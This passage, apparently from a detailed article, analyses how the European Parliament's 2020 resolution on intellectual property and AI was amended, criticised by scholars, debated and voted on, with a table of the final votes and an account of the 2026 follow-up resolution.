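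Séjourné's own amendments calling for an effective intellectual property system (16) and for safeguards against patent abuse (17) appear nearly unchanged in recital E. Members made larger changes to his amendment 141, which Parltrack gives in full. They removed its references to patent assertion entities and to the Commission's guidance on enforcement, and kept only a brief mention of abusive litigation in paragraph 20, which mainly concerns international negotiations. In the same paragraph, they replaced his demand for the "highest level" of protection for European developers with a request for balanced protection that promotes innovation.

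The patent recital improved, but one error remained. Recital G now states that mathematical methods are not patentable as such, and that patents can protect them within an AI system that helps produce a "further technical effect". This is the European Patent Office's term for an effect beyond the normal running of a program on a computer. But members still named Article 52(3) of the European Patent Convention as the source of this protection, the mistake that Séjourné had tried to correct in amendment 35. They also asked for a thorough assessment of what such patents would do. Paragraph 12 repeats the April draft's faulty list of conditions for a patent, a smaller error that no later stage corrected.

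INTA, the trademark association, quotes the report's provisions on human review as paragraphs 6, 12 and 13, but in the adopted text they are paragraphs 10, 16 and 17. INTA's numbers follow the April draft, so it was probably quoting the compromise amendments. The wording it quotes closely matches the adopted text, which is further evidence that plenary changed little.

### What members left out

Most of Breyer's other proposals failed. Members dropped his call to repeal the Database Directive and, in paragraph 19, welcomed a possible revision of it, as Benifei had suggested. They also left out the access to code that Breyer had wanted for the authorities and the public. Instead, in paragraph 12 they asked the Commission to look for ways to test products, for example in modules, without exposing trade secrets.

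Breyer had wanted to describe reverse engineering as being of core importance for innovation and research. The final wording of the same paragraph instead states that reverse engineering poses "legal challenges" and that the copyright and trade secret protections against it are crucial for innovation and research.

Something similar happened to his argument about biased training data. The adopted text repeats that more non-personal data can reduce bias, but calls this only "one of" the most efficient ways to do so. It then asks the Commission to consider using public domain data for training, although this was part of the material whose overuse he had blamed for the bias. Plenary voted on paragraph 18, which dealt with data, in two parts, so JURI's wording is less certain here than on ownership.

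Kaili and Gebhardt had asked for a legal duty to keep auditable records of training data, but members wrote only that such records could help trace the use of copyrighted works. They also dropped Maurel's condition for public funding.

### Did the compromise reverse Séjourné's position?

The Legal Affairs Committee (JURI) largely reversed Séjourné's position on artistic works. It gave reasons why AI-generated works might not qualify for copyright and relied on the personality test that he had tried to avoid. However, members did not rule copyright out. They also kept the ownership rule but made it conditional on copyright existing, which they doubted.

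Members strengthened the half of Séjourné's proposal that covered technical creations and weakened the other half. In April he had wanted to encourage both kinds of AI creation. In the compromise, that purpose appears only in the demand to protect technical creations, now with an explicit mention of investment. This wording gives some support to another possible reading, that Séjourné kept his main aim of protecting investment in what AI produces by shifting it to technical creations. But his draft had already covered technical creations, so the protection was not moved there from elsewhere.

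It is also unclear whether Séjourné was responsible for the technical half. None of his six amendments concerned paragraph 10, whereas Voss had proposed extending it to inventions and patents. The clause could just as easily have been a concession to Voss's group, the EPP, as Séjourné's fallback. The text doesn't show who traded what to get this wording.

Séjourné kept his argument for copyright in the report he tabled on 2 October (A9-0176/2020). His explanatory statement still proposed assessing copyright for AI-generated works, a few pages after the resolution set out members' doubts about it.

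### Scholarly criticism

The proposal to give copyright to the person who prepares and publishes a work comes from the explanatory statement, on which members do not vote, but Duque Lizarralde and Meinecke attributed it to Parliament in *Authorless AI-assisted productions*. They objected that it would contradict the EU's conception of copyright, citing the Court of Justice's originality test and its judgment in *Levola v Smilde*, which held that the term "work" must normally have a uniform meaning across the EU. The objection is sound, but members had relied on much the same originality test in the resolution.

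Garrigues also combined the two texts and concluded that Parliament was inclined to judge AI-generated work by the creative result. Parliament's own summaries made such mistakes easier to make. The summary of the committee report opens with sentences from the explanatory statement. The summary of the adopted text mentions the conditions for owning rights but omits the doubt about whether autonomous works can have copyright.

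Duque Lizarralde and Meinecke's other main criticism does apply to the resolution. They argued that AI-generated works, meaning works made without any human intervention, did not exist, because people select and prepare the training data, design the model, set its parameters and choose among its outputs. Their examples predate today's systems, which need much less direction from the user, but their legal point still holds. The difficult cases, which they called "authorless AI-assisted productions", are those in which people are involved but make no creative choices. An unedited machine translation, for example, is neither the work of an author using a tool nor a fully autonomous creation, so it doesn't fit either category in paragraph 14.

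*Trends and Developments in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), which Hugenholtz, Quintais and Gervais wrote with Hartmann and Allan for the Commission, offered a way to decide these cases under existing law. It divided creative work into conception, execution and redaction, or final editing. AI may dominate the execution, but a person who makes creative choices in planning or editing can still be an author if those choices show in the result. A studio that plans its jingle in detail and reworks the output could therefore have copyright, but if it only presses a button and releases whatever comes out, the jingle is not a work under copyright law.

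Even then, the studio might have some protection. Hugenholtz and colleagues pointed out that the producer of a sound recording has a related right in it, which requires neither originality nor a human author. In most cases the right would belong to the user of the AI system, not its developer. A competitor could not copy the studio's recording but could hire musicians to play the same tune. This would give the studio much of what Séjourné had wanted, without a new law. Duque Lizarralde and Meinecke noted that other scholars disagree, because they think that related rights, like copyright, are meant for human beings or that many such productions fail to meet the requirements.

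Text is harder to protect through related rights, which mostly cover sound, film and broadcasts. Hugenholtz and colleagues also warned that publishers might falsely name a person as the author of machine-made work, because EU law presumes that the named person is the author and lets that person sue. Paragraph 15 gives publishers more reason to do this, since it casts doubt on copyright for works that AI produces autonomously. Members proposed nothing to prevent such false attribution.

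The economic case for protection has critics too. Hugenholtz and colleagues would accept new rights in authorless output only if no other protection were available and solid evidence showed that the gap harmed the EU economy. Duque Lizarralde and Meinecke observed that creative AI was developing quickly without such rights. *IP and AI* (2024), an article in the journal *GRUR International*, criticises European law more broadly for allowing machine-made results to be protected without considering how far a person directed the machine. It does not discuss the 2020 resolution, but the criticism also applies to members' demand to protect technical creations, which makes no distinction based on human direction. Members' call for an impact assessment in paragraph 5 partly answers these objections, but they did not make the protection of technical creations depend on its findings.

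In its intellectual property action plan of 25 November 2020, the Commission adopted the main conclusions of Hugenholtz and colleagues' study and found the existing framework broadly suitable for AI-assisted creations, whereas Séjourné had said eight weeks earlier that it was not adapted to tomorrow's technologies. Parliament still treats the ownership question as open. *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence*, its resolution of 10 March 2026, cites the 2020 resolution and again lists the legal status of AI-generated content among the key questions to settle.

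## The plenary debate and the vote of 20 October 2020

Members debated Séjourné's report and five others on Monday 19 October 2020. Three concerned the planned Digital Services Act, a law on the duties of online platforms, and the other two were the companion reports by García del Blanco and Voss. According to the European Parliament's *Verbatim report of proceedings* (2020), members could for the first time speak from Parliament's offices in their own countries, because the pandemic kept many from travelling.

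Most of the debate was about online platforms. Three days earlier, a terrorist had murdered Samuel Paty, a French teacher, after a social media campaign against him, and speakers from several political groups mentioned the killing. Only a handful of the roughly 70 speeches discussed intellectual property in AI at any length.

### Séjourné's speech

Speaking from Paris, Séjourné said his report would protect innovation, adding a third form of protection to those in the ethics and liability reports. He asked the Commission for a "reset" of intellectual property, citing 3.3 million patent applications in the previous year and saying that the number kept rising. This is weak evidence for a reset, because the figure covers every field of technology and a rising number of applications suggests that inventors still find patents worth having.

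Séjourné then said that his report was about who owns the rights to intellectual work generated entirely by AI, but he didn't answer that question. He highlighted three recommendations: refusing AI legal personality, distinguishing AI-assisted from AI-generated creation, and adopting a large-scale data strategy. The first rules out AI as the owner, but none of them establishes whether, for example, a studio owns a jingle its software composed.

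Séjourné had offered an answer in April, but JURI had since attached conditions to it and cast doubt on whether such works could have copyright. He mentioned neither change. A rapporteur presents the committee's text in plenary, so his silence does not show that he had changed his mind. He used the rest of his time to call for an end to self-regulation by social networks, though he admitted this might be outside the scope of his report.

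### The Commission's answer

Margrethe Vestager, the Commission's executive vice-president for digital policy, replied to all six rapporteurs. She thanked Séjourné for "excellent work" and agreed that the EU needed intellectual property rights to become a leader in AI: "Without this, it will not happen." She said companies must be able to protect their AI inventions efficiently and also share them.

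She promised no law on the subject, but she announced two legislative proposals in response to the three platform reports and expected a legal framework for trustworthy AI. At the end of the debate she listed the most obvious laws to come: the Digital Services Act, the Digital Markets Act, legislation on AI, the Data Governance Act, the Data Act and a European digital identity. None of these was an intellectual property law, although two concerned access to data, which Séjourné had also asked for.

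In her closing speech, Vestager said she had just read a Danish newspaper article partly written by an AI system, and could not tell which parts the AI had written. If AI could write an opinion piece, a poem or music that people could not distinguish from human work, she said, it was time for democracy to catch up with technology. She was arguing for human control of AI, and said nothing during the debate about copyright in AI output.

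### Other members on intellectual property

Svenja Hahn, a German member of Séjourné's group, was more cautious than he was. She said that the EU did not need to start from scratch, because it already had rules on liability and intellectual property, and that it should look closely at which points needed updating. Her view was closer to the Commission's later position than Séjourné's reset was.

Andor Deli, who had drafted the transport committee's opinion, supported Séjourné. He argued that past protection strategies could not work for AI and urged the Commission to act as fast as possible. He wanted flexible rules for copyright, patents, trade marks, designs and trade secrets. He also asked for access to data and standard essential patents on equal and fair terms, so that carmakers, for example, could build automated vehicles without a patent owner blocking them.

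Tiemo Wölken, the Socialists' shadow rapporteur, gave the fullest speech on the subject after Séjourné's. He said AI depended on the availability of data, and developers had to share it to prevent discrimination and break up data monopolies. His group therefore rejected data ownership and any rule that would have the same effect in practice. He also wanted proper protection for human creators' work, because AI could increasingly produce works with no human input.

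These two aims are easier to reconcile for some data than for others. A carmaker's sensor readings are not anyone's creative work, so sharing them does not harm artists. But a collection of recordings is both training data and the product of human work, and Wölken did not say which aim should take priority when a developer wants to use it.

Ivan Štefanec, a Slovak EPP member who had followed the report in IMCO, put the ownership question most directly. Until recently, he said, intellectual property had been fairly clear: someone made something, and anyone who copied it without permission broke the law. Now legislators had to ask who would own an AI system's creations, who would be responsible for its decisions, and what would happen if AI began to create itself. He conceded that this might seem premature but wanted clear rules in place beforehand. He also said that even the most complex machine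 is the product of human thought and work. That could be a reason to give someone rights in the machine's output, but it doesn't identify which person should have them, since the programmer, the user and the musicians whose recordings trained the system all contributed work.

Other speakers treated patents as a measure of how Europe compared with its competitors. Geert Bourgeois, a Belgian member of the ECR group, said the EU had too few patents and asked Vestager to set numerical targets. Jean-Lin Lacapelle, a French member of ID, said every patent Europeans failed to file was a weapon for their foreign competitors. Sabrina Pignedoli, an Italian member who belonged to no political group, returned to a dispute from the committee stage. She wanted to protect the patents behind AI systems but also to give judges and police access to those systems during investigations.

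Only three of the six shadow rapporteurs spoke, and only Wölken discussed rights in AI output. Emmanuel Maurel of the Left mentioned intellectual property only in connection with counterfeit goods on Amazon and Alibaba. Patrick Breyer of the Greens made one remark on the report, objecting to a passage about biometrics. Brando Benifei, who had tried to delete the ownership clause in May, welcomed all three AI reports as a source of trust for citizens and legal certainty for companies. Nobody argued about the ownership clause, now paragraph 15. The groups had evidently settled that dispute in September.

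Gilles Lebreton, speaking for ID, said that the three AI reports had broadly achieved their aim by keeping AI under human control. He objected to a possible new EU agency and to the use of AI to remove hate speech. The second objection was aimed at the ethics report.

Two communist members rejected the approach of the whole package. Sandra Pereira of Portugal, who sat with the Left, saw some positive points but said the reports favoured capital and would relieve producers and manufacturers of responsibility. She wanted AI to shorten working hours without loss of income. Lefteris Nikolaou-Alavanos of Greece, who belonged to no group, argued that the new technologies served the profits of monopolies and that the reports would help them escape blame. Neither member raised a specific objection to Séjourné's text.

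### The four recorded votes

Plenary normally holds a single vote on the whole text of a committee report. A political group, or a twentieth of all members, can ask for a separate vote on a single paragraph, or for a split vote, in which members vote on a paragraph in parts and can remove a few words without losing the rest. In the debate, Wölken said that opponents had requested a split vote on paragraph 17 of his own report on digital services, and he warned that it would weaken the protection against targeted advertising.

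Parltrack lists four recorded votes on Séjourné's report: one on paragraph 9, one on each of two parts of paragraph 18, and one on the whole resolution. It gives no tallies for the first three and does not name the group that requested them.

Members evidently kept paragraph 9, because it is in the adopted text. It recommends assessing the effects of AI on intellectual property by sector and by type of right, as Séjourné had proposed in April. JURI had added several points, including a statement from the internal market committee that all companies are entitled to equally effective protection, and a call to help start-ups and smaller firms protect their products. Any of these additions could have prompted the request for a separate vote.

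The final votes on the three AI reports were as follows:

| Report | For | Against | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intellectual property (Séjourné) | 612 | 66 | 12 |
| Ethics (García del Blanco) | 559 | 44 | 88 |
| Liability (Voss) | 626 | 25 | 40 |

Of the three reports, Séjourné's received the most votes against, and it had also been the only one to meet any opposition in JURI's final votes. It had by far the fewest abstentions. Its opponents outnumbered abstainers by more than five to one, whereas twice as many members abstained on the ethics report as voted against it.

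Parltrack does not break down the final vote by group. The Left had only about 40 members at the time, so it cannot have supplied all 66 votes against. The Greens may also have voted against, since JURI had rejected most of Breyer's proposals, but Breyer did not say in the debate how he would vote. Members could explain their votes only in writing, in at most 400 words. In the debate, Pereira and Nikolaou-Alavanos came closest to arguing for a vote against.

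### How the tracing-app sentence disappeared

The text adopted in plenary omits one sentence that was in JURI's report and had begun as amendment 21 in the transport committee. In it, according to the European Parliament's summary of the committee report, members highlighted an increasing need for AI in "remote or biometric recognition technologies", such as tracing apps in transport and tourism, as a new way of dealing with Covid-19 and future health crises. They added that fundamental rights, privacy and personal data needed protection.

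The passage was odd for a report on intellectual property, and its example was poor. Most European tracing apps in 2020 used Bluetooth to record which phones had been near each other. They did not recognise anyone's face, voice or fingerprints, so needing such apps did not imply needing biometric recognition.

In the debate, Breyer said that the passage on biometric surveillance had nothing to do with the report on AI and intellectual property and that Parliament needed to delete it. Members of other groups shared his worry about the technology, though not necessarily his view of the passage. Maurel called for a European moratorium on facial recognition, and Hahn rejected mass surveillance by automatic face recognition. Séjourné said that image recognition was useful in smartphones but that police states abused it. Andrus Ansip, a former Commission vice-president from Estonia, wrote that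 he was firmly against banning public authorities from using facial recognition.

Members most likely removed the sentence through the split vote on paragraph 18. Pedro Silva Pereira, who chaired part of Monday's sitting, said that members would take all votes in that day's voting session by roll call, under the same procedure as in recent sessions. If this also applied on Tuesday, any vote on an amendment to Séjourné's report should have left a record, but Parltrack lists none. In that case, members could have changed the text only by rejecting paragraph 9 or some part of paragraph 18. Both paragraphs are still in the resolution, so the remaining possibility is that members rejected part of paragraph 18.

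In a split vote, the disputed words usually form the second part, so members probably approved the main text on data and rejected the sentence on biometric recognition. This is an inference, because Parltrack gives neither the wording of the two parts nor the results.

If the inference is right, this was the only change plenary made to JURI's text. It was a small success for Breyer after his defeats in committee. Removing the sentence kept the resolution from endorsing a need for biometric recognition, but did not commit Parliament to opposing it.

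### Two errors in accounts of the vote

INTA dated the approval to 21 October, the day it published its notice, but the resolution is dated 20 October. A late vote may explain the mistake. Agence Europe's *Digital services, reports of European Parliament have been adopted* (2020) describes final votes on the platform reports late on Tuesday evening, after votes on amendments in the afternoon. If the final vote on Séjourné's report came in the same round, many people would have learned the result on Wednesday.

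The other error is in the law firm Wiggin's *European Parliament adopts report on Artificial Intelligence and intellectual property rights*, which says that members wanted only humans to own intellectual property rights. The resolution allows natural or legal persons, including companies, to own them. The European Parliament's own summary of the adopted text describes this correctly.

Wiggin's version correctly excludes AI systems, which members did not want to treat as persons. But it would also exclude the studio that released a jingle, leaving only an individual employee or freelancer as a possible owner.

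### What followed adoption

Parliament sent the resolution to the Council and the Commission, neither of which had to propose or adopt a law. Parltrack lists no written Commission reply to the resolution, though its list may be incomplete. The Commission did reply to Lebreton's report on military AI. Apart from Vestager's speech, the closest to a reply on Séjourné's report is the Commission's intellectual property action plan of November 2020.

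Some later laws match parts of the resolution. In April 2021 the Commission proposed the AI Act as a regulation, the form members had requested in paragraph 3, but the Act does not settle who owns AI output. Under the Data Act, which Vestager had mentioned in the debate, the special right in databases no longer covers data generated by connected products such as cars. In paragraph 19, members had welcomed a possible revision of the Database Directive. It is hard to credit the resolution with either result, because García del Blanco's report also called for a regulation on AI, and the Commission had been considering changes to the database rules since February 2020.

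Parliament returned to the subject on 10 March 2026, when it adopted a resolution on copyright and generative AI with Voss as rapporteur. The vote was 460 to 71, with 88 abstentions, a smaller majority than Séjourné's. In Cineuropa's *The European Parliament sends a clear message*, Voss says he took up the subject because of technological developments and an "imbalance in rights".

In the 2020 resolution, members doubted whether works that AI produces autonomously could qualify for copyright. In a 2026 resolution, members cited the earlier one and still listed the question as open, but they were more concerned with the human works that developers use for training. According to the European Parliament's summary, they found current copyright law insufficient for licensing such material and recommended an additional legal framework.

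This was a change for Voss, who had called existing copyright law fit for purpose in his amendments to Séjourné's draft. Six years later he still favoured licences, but no longer thought existing law was enough to secure them.
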